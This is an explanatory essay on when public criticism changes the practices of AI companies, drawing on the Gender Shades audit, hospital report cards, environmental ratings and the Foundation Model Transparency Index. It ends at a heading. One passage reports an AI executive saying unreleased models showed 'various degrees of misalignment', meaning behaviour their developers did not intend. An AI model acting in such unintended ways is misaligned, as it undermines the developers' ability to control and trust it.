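# When public criticism improves the practices of AI companies and AI safety organizations

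## What counts as a critique, and what counts as an improvement

AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop large artificial intelligence models. Safety organizations mainly do AI safety research, evaluation, forecasting or advocacy. A public critique is a published claim that a named organization's work or conduct has a specific fault. "This company released its model before finishing the tests it had promised" is a critique, but "AI is moving too fast" is not, because it doesn't name an organization.

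Some people think public criticism corrects real faults. *Critiques of non-existent AI safety labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people need not hold back from criticizing safety labs, even if they have never started one. It adds that criticism is most useful when the work matters and the problems are strange enough that people are probably making mistakes.

The rival answer is that public criticism mostly rewards shallow complaints that are easy to see. Astral Codex Ten's *criticism of criticism of criticism*, a 2022 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, comes close to this view. Its main target is effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, which overlaps heavily with AI safety. On the movement's forum, a careful post by a community leader might get 25 or 50 upvotes, while an attack on a favored approach to development aid got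 389. Alexander also writes that psychiatrists will cheerfully agree that their field is systemically racist, but get annoyed if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine and not ordinary ketamine. The broad charge is easier to accept because it doesn't require any particular psychiatrist to change, whereas the question about ketamine implies that the doctor being asked is failing their own patients.

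That observation describes people well, but it is weak evidence about organizations. Upvotes measure what readers enjoy, and the post with 389 upvotes attacked a fairly specific policy. Sweeping charges mostly fall outside the definition above, so the harder question is which specific critiques get results. Evidence on this comes from controlled comparisons, repeated scorecards, case histories and studies of criticism in science.

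Different kinds of critics see different things. Former staff know what happens inside. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed warned that the firings could discourage colleagues from raising concerns. Journalists criticize safety organizations as well as companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Advocacy groups such as The Midas Project, a nonprofit, monitor companies and campaign against them. Academics sometimes join advocates to produce a report, as in the July 2026 assessment described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios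 pointed out that the institute behind the assessment has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panelists share those worries. This is a reason to check the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong. Other critics write on forums or in newsletters, often working alone from public documents.

### A ladder of outcomes

An organization can respond to a critique in ways that cost it very different amounts. From cheapest to dearest:

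1. No reply.
2. A reply, which may be an apology, a rebuttal or a thank-you.
3. A promise to act.
4. A changed rule: the organization rewrites a policy or other written commitment.
5. A changed practice: its staff do something different.
6. A change that lasts a year or more.

Zach Stein-Perlman's experience with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is on the bottom rung. In 2025 he called its new safety framework (a company's published rules for what it will do if its models reach stated levels of danger) "dreadful". A week later, xAI had not replied, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, which lists his newsletter. OpenAI reached the third rung in November 2026, when it pledged to limit its use of nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to cover the energy infrastructure costs of future data centers that it owns and operates, according to *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers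 Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026). Whether the company then behaves differently is a separate question, which nobody could answer on the day of the announcement.

Advertising a company's good deeds without addressing the criticism also counts as no reply on the ladder. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 cases of a US-listed firm facing a boycott between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases in which each firm advertised its good deeds, such as charity or environmental work. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before the boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, while the firms' other press releases did not increase. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott.

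Political scientists built a similar sequence for governments that abuse human rights. In *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of a 2013 book, Risse and Ropp describe five phases: repression, denial, tactical concessions (such as freeing a few prisoners), acceptance of the norm in law and official language, and sustained compliance. They distinguish between commitment, when a government or firm accepts a rule as binding, and compliance, when it follows the rule over time. In *Human Rights*, Risse and Börzel (2012) summarize the statistical research. They report that ratifying a treaty does not by itself lead to compliance, and that some researchers even thought violations got worse afterwards. A safety framework is a commitment in this sense, so you learn little about what companies do by counting their frameworks.

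Responses that fall short of a change in practice can still matter. A promise, for example, gives critics something to quote later. Risse and Ropp found that concessions governments considered minor helped domestic opponents organize, and that even an outraged denial started a conversation.

Organizations can skip rungs, for instance by quietly fixing a fault and never answering the critic. Reaching a high rung is also not necessarily an improvement, because an improvement has to reduce the fault without creating a bigger one. In the forum discussion *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, one writer worries that if campaigns use company leaders' frank statements about AI risk to damage their reputations, those leaders will say less in future. That would be a change in practice, possibly a lasting one, but it would leave the public worse off.

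### Whether the critique caused the change

If a company changes a practice a month after a critic complained about it, the criticism may not have caused the change. The company may have already planned it, a regulator or staff may have demanded it, or a competitor may have done it first.

OpenAI's data center pledges came two days after US voters backed limits on data center construction. Two days is little time to draft a national framework, so OpenAI probably began work on it before the vote, perhaps because it expected the result. Local critics, voters and the company's own planning could each have contributed, and we can't separate their effects from the timing alone. The causes of OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some of its work are also hard to separate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described that decision alongside a string of cyber incidents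 at every major lab, worry among researchers across the industry, and chief executive Sam Altman's statement that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behavior that their developers did not intend. Criticism from someone who had called for a pause would be only one of many possible causes.

Regulators claim credit too. In January 2026, the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, said in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* that its engagement had led to changes in generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. That may be true, but the authority is assessing its own work, and anyone who had complained publicly about the same products could make a similar claim.

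Even Alexander's example of a good critique has this problem. It argued that the criminal justice program of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was much less effective than the funder's other programs. The critique was specific, it upset identifiable people, and it clearly implied that Open Philanthropy should cancel the program, but Open Philanthropy had already done so.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, doubted that anyone can reliably credit a political change to one campaign. They compared two huge American efforts of similar design, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck". They also warned against judging success too early, because even the celebrated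 Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone over the following years. Requiring a change to last only one year is therefore a lenient test, since it could still be undone later.

One way to test whether a critique caused a change is to look at similar organizations that nobody criticized. If they changed as well, the critique probably wasn't the cause, unless it influenced them too. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that when the US workplace safety agency publicized one facility's violations, other facilities improved their compliance. When a critique spreads this way, a simple comparison would understate its effect.

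Remembered successes are also a poor sample because many failures go unrecorded. Brayden King's study of 133 boycotts against 177 firms, which Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarized, found that about 25% won a concession. The study included only boycotts that national newspapers had noticed. McDonnell and King, whose sample has the same gap, thought firms probably did nothing about the boycotts that the papers ignored. If so, the success rate across all boycotts is well below 25%. Risse and Börzel note a similar argument about human rights research, that studies of a few chosen countries reach more hopeful conclusions than studies of many. Some successes are missing too, because people forget the faults that an organization fixed without telling anyone. But more failures than successes probably go unrecorded, because critics have good reason to retell their victories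 and nobody has much reason to list the complaints that failed.

### Salience and severity

Salience is how easily people notice a fault, understand it and pass it on. Severity is how much harm the fault does, or could do, if it stays. The two vary separately, as some made-up cases show:

- A chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, and the screenshots spread. The fault is salient and severe.
- A bar chart at a product launch has bars that don't match their numbers. Everyone can see the mistake, and it hardly matters.
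- A bug in the scoring of a biological weapons test makes a dangerous model look safe. The fault is severe, and perhaps four people in the world would spot it.
- The system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, has a wrong page number in an appendix. Few notice, and nothing follows.

The seriousness of a criticism and the attention it gets are separate but can be related. McDonnell and King mention a 2001 boycott of Toyota over a racially offensive advertisement, which got more coverage than a string teachers' boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cellists look nerdy. If more serious criticisms always got more attention, organizations could use headlines to judge which ones matter, but the bug in the weapons test is the reason to doubt that they always do.

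The worry can be stated exactly with two measures from statistics. Precision is the share of selected critiques that concern serious faults, and recall is the share of serious faults that get selected. Suppose an organization receives 100 complaints, each about a different fault, and 20 of the faults are serious. It has time to answer only ten complaints, so it answers those that people shared most.

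Suppose two of those ten are serious. Precision is 2/10, or 20%, and recall is 2/20, or 10%. The organization would have done as well, on average, by picking ten complaints at random, because a fifth of all the complaints are serious. Now suppose eight of the ten are serious. Precision rises to 80% and recall to 40%. This is a good result, but twelve serious faults remain. Recall could not have exceeded 50%, because the organization could answer only ten complaints and twenty were serious.

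The arithmetic overstates recall, because some faults draw no complaint. If outsiders have missed another 20 serious faults, recall falls to 5% when two of the answered complaints are serious and to 20% when eight are, while precision stays the same. An organization can therefore have an excellent record of answering the right critiques while most of its serious faults go uncorrected.

### How criticism could work

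Criticism could change an organization through four main mechanisms, and they predict different things about which faults get fixed.

The simplest way criticism leads to improvement is by telling an organization about a fault that it didn't know about and wants to fix once it knows. If criticism works this way, faults that are specific, checkable and unknown to the people responsible should get fixed however little attention the critique gets, and a private email should work about as well as a public post. Telling an organization what it already knows should achieve nothing.

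Criticism damages a reputation by reaching an audience, and the evidence for this from other industries is fairly strong. King found that a boycotted firm's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage, even where customers kept buying. In an account of his work from Northwestern University, he calls media attention the best predictor of whether a boycott succeeds, ahead of the number of people who sign a petition. A study of 342 protests, described in BYU News' *stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, found that a target's shares fell 0.1% for every paragraph in *The New York Times*, while the size of the protest made no difference. If criticism affects AI companies the same way, they will fix only the faults that attract attention, however severe the others are. Organizations will also do only as much as it takes to end the coverage, which may well be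 to make a promise. King advised highly admired firms to concede early, so the most admired AI organizations will probably concede first.

Public criticism can also help insiders who already agree with it win an argument they were losing. The best support comes from Johnson's workplace safety study. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that firms improved after a nearby violator was exposed, but only in areas where unions were strong. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity helped workers press demands, provided they already had some power. This mechanism favors faults that staff understand and care about, including technical ones that would not interest newspaper readers. It should fail where staff are afraid to speak, which is why the dismissed OpenAI researchers' warning about their colleagues matters beyond their own cases.

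Finally, a critique can reach customers or regulators, who then apply pressure. Regulators act on faults the law already covers, so this route should correct data protection breaches well before it corrects weak tests for future dangers. Customers respond to what affects or offends them. Risse and Börzel expect a boycott to hurt a small firm more than a giant, although they note that campaigners cost the oil company Shell serious revenue over rights violations in Nigeria. AI companies have seemed hard to move through consumer pressure. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reported in April that the leading labs showed little interest in responding to the consumer backlash, and suggested that they might regret it once they sell shares to the public.

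These mechanisms can operate together, so a single success rarely shows which one caused it. The most informative cases are severe faults that hardly anyone outside the organization has noticed. If organizations fix those after a critique, information or insiders must have contributed, because there was no public pressure.

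## Comparing organizations that were publicly named with those that were not

Critics rarely leave some organizations unnamed for comparison, because they want to name every organization that deserves it. One AI project came fairly close to such a comparison, and researchers in Wisconsin came closer in a study of hospitals.

### The Gender Shades audit

Gender Shades is an audit of AI software that guesses whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini began it in 2016 as her master's thesis at MIT, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page from the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group she founded. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), prepared for a congressional hearing, she recalled that facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

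Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. App developers build these services into their own software, so one vendor's mistakes can affect many people who don't know whose software they are using.

Some existing collections of test photographs had as few as 22.5% women or 5.4% darker-skinned people, so a product could score well on them while often failing on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament. It was 44.6% women and 46.4% darker-skinned people. A dermatologist judged skin type, and Buolamwini and Gebru then calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

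*Gender Shades* tested three companies' facial analysis software in May 2017. The companies received the paper on December 19, with their names removed, which gave them time to respond before the results became public. Security researchers similarly notify companies before disclosing a software vulnerability. *The New York Times* reported the results on February 9, 2018, and linked to the full paper, which named the companies. The paper was presented at a conference on February 24.

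*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reran the benchmark on August 21, 2018, on the latest versions of the three products. It also tested two products that Gender Shades had not covered, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company.

The table below shows the percentage of all faces that each product got wrong, and the difference between its error rates for its worst and best groups. The worst group was always darker-skinned women. The products made almost no mistakes on their best group, so the difference is close to the error rate for darker-skinned women.

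| Company | Named in the 2018 paper | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 (points) | Gap, August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |

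All three named companies had released new versions of their products. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, although IBM's product still misclassified about one in six. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women, roughly the same as the named companies' rates before the audit.

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is stronger evidence that the audit led to the improvements than timing alone. The products improved most on the group the audit had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They were already close to perfect on lighter-skinned men, so almost any improvement had to be in other groups.

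IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. These counts almost certainly start from the private notice in December, because Buolamwini showed IBM's updated results when the study came out in February. That would put IBM's release on February 23, two weeks after the newspaper story, so IBM had probably done most of the work before the criticism became public. A private email alone might not have been enough, though, because IBM also knew that publication was coming.

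### The missing measurement

The obvious reading of the table is that companies fix their products when someone names them. To check this, you would compare the change at the named companies with the change at the unnamed ones:

effect of naming = (named, 2018 − named, 2017) − (unnamed, 2018 − **unnamed, 2017**)

Nobody ran the benchmark on Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017, so we don't know whether those products were improving, getting worse or staying the same.

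We can still put rough limits on the effect of naming without knowing the unnamed companies' error rates in 2017. Among the named companies, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell least, by 17.7 points. For Amazon to have improved as much, its product would have had to get about 49% of darker-skinned women wrong in 2017, which is close to random guessing. The worst product in the original audit got about 35% wrong. If Amazon's had started there too, it improved by about 3 points without being named, and the effect of naming on IBM shrinks from about 18 points to about 14. Kairos would have needed to start at only about 40% to match IBM, so it is harder to rule out that it improved as much. Still, it is hard to argue that Face++, whose gap narrowed by 30 points, was improving anyway. The effect of naming could be a good deal smaller than it appears, but it probably isn't zero.

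The comparison has other problems that a 2017 measurement would not solve. It covers only five companies, and the ones to be named were not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon for comparison after learning that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the criticism and may already have started work on its product, in which case the comparison understates the audit's effect. The three named companies each received a private warning as well as public exposure, so we can't tell from their results which of the two mattered.

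### Beyond the benchmark

A company can raise its score on a test without improving its product much. The auditors made this harder by not sharing the photographs with any company between the two tests, but the paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the set. IBM did replicate the audit, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was more than 99% confident, and anyone who relied on its announcement would have thought the problem was almost solved.

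Fixing errors on one task also did not fix them on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. This is arguably the more severe fault, since a false match can lead the police to pursue the wrong person.

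The response to the audit also created a new problem with consent. The companies' statements suggest that they relied heavily on more varied training photographs. To address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had found, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Whether the episode counts as an improvement depends partly on how much weight you give to their lack of consent.

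In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equity in the United States, IBM shut down its audited service and left the face recognition business. Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of its audited product, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its own until Congress passed a law. Gender Shades probably contributed, because Amazon shareholders had cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling to law enforcement. But the protests explain the timing much better than the audit does. Gender Shades had named Microsoft but not Amazon, yet both companies made roughly the same concession.

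### Public reports and private ones

The hospital experiment better separates the effect of publicity from that of information. In 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buy health care around Madison, Wisconsin, published *QualityCounts*, a report that graded 24 local hospitals on deaths and complications. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals. The researchers randomly divided the 98 into two groups, and sent one group private reports on their own performance and the other group nothing. Seven hospitals had unusable data, which left 115.

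The Madison newspaper carried the public report as an insert, and employers mailed it to their workers' homes. The report ranked the hospitals from best to worst. Eight hospitals got poor marks for obstetrics.

About nine months later, the researchers asked the hospitals which of seven activities they were using to improve obstetric care. The publicly graded hospitals reported an average of 3.4, those with private reports 2.5, and those with no report 2.0. The difference was much larger among the 34 hospitals with poor obstetric scores. Hospitals saw hemorrhage after delivery as a major reason for those scores, and 88% of the publicly graded ones said they were working to reduce it, compared with 27% of those with private reports and 9% of those with no report.

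The hospitals that received private reports got the same bad news about themselves, and most did not act on it, so information alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Publicity also angered the hospitals. Staff at the publicly graded hospitals rated the validity of the data 2.1 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 at the hospitals with private reports. Among the publicly graded hospitals, those with the worst scores had the lowest opinion of the data. Yet those hospitals were doing the most to improve, so a hostile reply to a critique is poor evidence that the critique has failed.

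All of this evidence comes from what hospitals said about themselves, and a hospital can list many activities without making childbirth safer. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) therefore checked medical results over the following two years. Of the eight publicly graded hospitals that had started with poor obstetric scores, only one still had a poor score. Two-thirds of the poor scorers that received private reports still had poor scores, as did almost as large a share of those that received no report.

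Eight hospitals is a small number, and a second analysis was less clear. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much the scores varied, the hospitals with private reports had improved about as much as the publicly graded ones, and both groups had improved more than the hospitals with no report. The publicly graded hospitals did better than those with private reports only when the researchers excluded one large regional hospital, the only publicly graded one whose rating had fallen. I would not rely on a result that depends on that exclusion. In both analyses, hospitals with public reports improved more than hospitals with no report.

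Random assignment doesn't help with that comparison either, because only the hospitals that got a private report or no report were randomly assigned. The 24 publicly graded hospitals were the ones in the Alliance's area. They looked similar to the others at the start, but they had dealt with the Alliance before and may have been more likely to respond to it.

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients from low-rated hospitals to high-rated ones. Two years later, only 10% of the people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, though many remembered which hospitals had done badly and almost half had talked to others about it. Hospitals with poor scores had expected the report to hurt their image but not to reduce their market share. Concern about reputation therefore seems to have influenced them more than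 lost business did. This may partly reflect local conditions, since most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, and patients who wanted to switch hospitals usually had to switch doctors too.

Publicity led hospitals to do more work on obstetrics and heart care, which the report had graded, without visibly changing their wider priorities. When the researchers asked which of 17 areas had received most of the hospitals' improvement work that year, all three groups gave similar answers, led by pain control, restraints and preventing falls. Gender Shades had a similarly narrow effect, improving gender classification but not face matching.

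Hibbard and colleagues thought that a public report would work only if hospitals expected another one within a year or two. The Alliance had not published a second report by the time of the 2005 study, so expecting one may have been enough. This is relevant to AI companies, which now receive repeated grades for transparency and safety.

### Ratings that firms did not ask for

Companies with shareholders might respond differently from nonprofit hospitals. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings that help investors pick socially responsible companies. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. Poorly rated firms later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters*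 (2015).

These ratings were not assigned at random. Heavy polluters usually have more emissions to cut, and they might have made some of the easiest cuts anyway. Comparing them with unrated firms helps only to the extent that those firms had similar room to improve. The comparison is also better evidence of the direction of change than of its size, since a cut larger than other firms made could still be small.

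Gender Shades fits the point about low-cost improvements well. The companies it named gave up very little by fixing their products' errors on darker-skinned women, because the fixes made the products more accurate overall. Delaying a profitable model would cost an AI company much more, and none of these studies shows how often critics succeed when they ask for that.

Ratings can also affect firms that never receive one. In *Can ratings have indirect effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied how a firm's pollution changed as more of its peers received environmental ratings. Firms with more rated peers often cut their emissions, and could do so even when they were unrated themselves. The size of the effect depended on the competition and regulation a firm faced. Johnson found a similar spillover in workplace safety.

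A good rating can lead a firm to do less of what earned it. KLD, the agency whose environmental ratings Sharkey and Bromley used, also rated firms as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. One of its founders hoped this would shame other firms into giving more, or at least encourage them to. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that firms that earned the generous rating then cut their giving by about 25%. A firm that has passed a public threshold may feel it can relax, so a critic who praises the best performers could weaken their practices somewhat, even while improving those of the worst.

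### How often AI audits lead to change

Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked more widely, reviewing 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It looked for consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall, a new company policy or a government ban, and concluded that such impact is "fairly uncommon". Deborah Raji, who led the Gender Shades follow-up, co-wrote the paper, so its conclusion can hardly be attributed to hostility towards audits.

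This does not measure how often naming companies fails. Some of the 341 papers discuss auditing methods without auditing anything. Many others examine public datasets or open-source models, often because companies won't disclose what they trained their products on. Such an audit can find a serious fault without identifying a particular company's product that needs fixing. The collection also comes from computing conferences and leaves out general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, which may have published some prominent audits.

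Outside auditors also struggle to get the information they need because they have no contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues note that companies may retaliate against auditors or attack their methods, and Buolamwini told Congress that she had faced "corporate hostility" for publishing evidence of bias in an existing product. Gender Shades did not need inside access because anyone could sign up for the services it tested and count their mistakes. A critic who suspects that a company botched an internal safety test usually cannot check this from outside.

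## Repeated scorecards of AI companies

AI companies are graded much more often than the Madison hospitals were. Since October 2023, two projects have published seven scorecards between them, each grading several companies on the same criteria. The companies' transparency grades rose sharply and then fell, and their safety grades have mostly stayed poor. Both should be climbing if the prospect of another grade is what makes organizations improve. However, the graders changed their methods, which explains much of the movement in the grades.

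### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies publish about their main foundation model, a large, general-purpose AI model that people build other products on. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The index has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions with a written standard for what counts as a yes, and a company gets one point for each yes. About a third concern what went into the model, such as training data, human labor, computing power and energy. Another third concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The rest concern how the company distributes the model and how people use it.

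Companies earn points only for disclosure. A company that reveals how much energy it used to train its model gets the point whether it used a little or a lot, and one that publishes its risk test results gets the point even if they are bad.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and discussed the rest. Every company then saw its draft scores and could reply by pointing out mistakes or disclosing more. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average final score was 9.7 points higher than the average draft score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses, gained 19 points at this stage. Letting companies reply makes the scores more accurate, but a company whose staff have time to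 answer will score higher than an equally open company whose staff don't.

### From 37 to 58 to 41

In 2023 the researchers searched for information that ten companies had already made public. The average score was 37, and the best was 54. The average rose to 58 across 14 companies in May 2024, then fell to 41 across 13 companies in December 2025.

The questions stayed the same between the first two editions, but the method of answering them changed. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit their own reports on all 100 indicators, and 14 of the 19 they approached did so. Companies could now get points for facts that a search would have missed. In 2025, the team searched for information on six companies that had not submitted reports, and an AI agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators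 per company. Some of the 2024 improvement therefore probably came from information that had already been public.

However, companies disclosed information they had never made public before on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used, or explained how they enforced their rules for users. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, this new information accounted for about half their points. On the ladder of outcomes, publishing new information is a changed practice, though a modest one.

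AI21 Labs and OpenAI are useful to compare because the researchers assessed each company on the same model in both years. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75, mostly because the company wrote down what it already knew. OpenAI had the same opportunity, but its score rose only from 48 to 49.

It is less clear that the poor grades of 2023 caused the improvement. IBM, Mistral and Writer, which were first graded in 2024, scored 64, 55 and 56. Six companies graded in 2023 and in every edition since averaged 54. If public embarrassment had driven the change, the newcomers should have done worse, as Amazon and Kairos did in the follow-up to Gender Shades. They didn't, which suggests that asking companies to fill in a report raised scores more than the earlier grades did. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers had volunteered and could have studied the 2023 questions.

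Bommasani and colleagues say that companies rarely reveal why they change, and they claim only that the index "likely contributes" to these changes. They expect it to work by giving journalists, customers and investors something to press companies about, setting concrete targets, and giving more influence to employees who already want more openness. They also cite a study of an older index that ranked technology companies on privacy and free expression. The study, based on interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies.

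The 2025 drop is even harder to interpret than the rise, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. A company could previously get a point for the uninformative statement that its language model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

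The set of companies changed too. Five of the 2024 companies left, and four joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The four new companies averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by 6 points, from 55 to 49. The headline average fell by 17, so about two-thirds of that drop came from grading different companies. Of the nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, despite the harder questions, while the other seven fell by an average of 15. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the new criteria and the new companies, but its title makes the decline sound more general than it was.

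Six companies have scores from all three years, which makes them the fairest comparison available.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 | +7 |

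All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. The small falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google could easily have come from stricter questions. (Anthropic also didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers wrote one for it.) Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent of the six in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025, and their falls are too large to dismiss that way.

Some of the points were lost because companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much text it had trained its model on, how much computing power and energy the training used, and how much carbon it emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model, and wrote that its computing suppliers had sustainability programs. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta had listed the behaviors it said it trained an earlier model to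 avoid, but it published no technical report for Llama 4 and no such list.

Companies left their old disclosures in place but chose not to publish the same facts about their new models. A disclosure therefore goes out of date when the company replaces the model it describes, usually within a year or two, and critics have to win the same concession again. Still, AI21 Labs has kept most of its gain, and Amazon has kept nearly all of its gain.

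Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The team graded six of the others anyway. Ten more, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, got no grade, so they avoided the risk of a bad one by staying out. Microsoft had submitted a report the year before. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

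In 2025, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. To see how much of this gap came from who wrote the report, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for which any disclosure would already be public, such as whether the company had released its model for download. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others 3.5. So the companies that take part do seem to be more open, but the difference is proportionally smaller than in the overall scores.

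No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Scores in the next one will be harder to interpret, because the European Union's AI Act now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores. If it does, the rise will be mainly due to the law, though the index may have contributed a little, since its 2023 edition informed the drafting of the Act's transparency rules.

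### Why the biggest companies end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, compared with 95 for IBM and 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because a large company wants to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gains little from a high one, so it discloses only enough to stay off the bottom.

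The three-year scores offer some support for the theory. In 2023 these five companies were 42 points apart, from Amazon's 12 to Meta's 54. The gap shrank to 19 points in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon had the lowest score of any company in the first edition and made the largest gain of the five, while Meta and OpenAI started near the top and lost their lead. But you would expect roughly the same pattern by chance, since unusually high and low first scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

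Other evidence fits less well with the idea that large companies are determined to avoid a low rank. The big five are in the middle of the 2025 table partly because four newcomers did so badly. Among the nine companies that were also graded in 2024, the five rank fourth to eighth, with only Mistral below them. Meta probably wouldn't have let its score halve if it were determined to avoid a low rank, and xAI, which is also large and famous, scored 14.

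Lawsuits, competition and large policy departments may explain much of the pattern. The big five score considerably worse than other companies on what went into their models and slightly better on how people use them. Companies that face copyright lawsuits have good reason to say little about their training data, and companies in an expensive race have reason to hide how much computing power they use. The big five can also afford large policy departments, which write the usage rules and privacy policies that earn points in the last third of the index. Together, these factors would keep their scores neither very high nor very low, even if nobody at these companies cared about their rank.

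The theory's claim that a high rank brings little reward is better supported than its claim that companies work to avoid a low one, which rests mostly on Amazon's rise after 2023. The three companies at the top of the 2025 table, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, whose buyers may want to know what a model was trained on before they take on its risks. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. Most people who use a chatbot never ask what it was trained on. Amazon does not fit this pattern, because the researchers also count it as a seller to businesses and it scored only 39.

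### Grading safety

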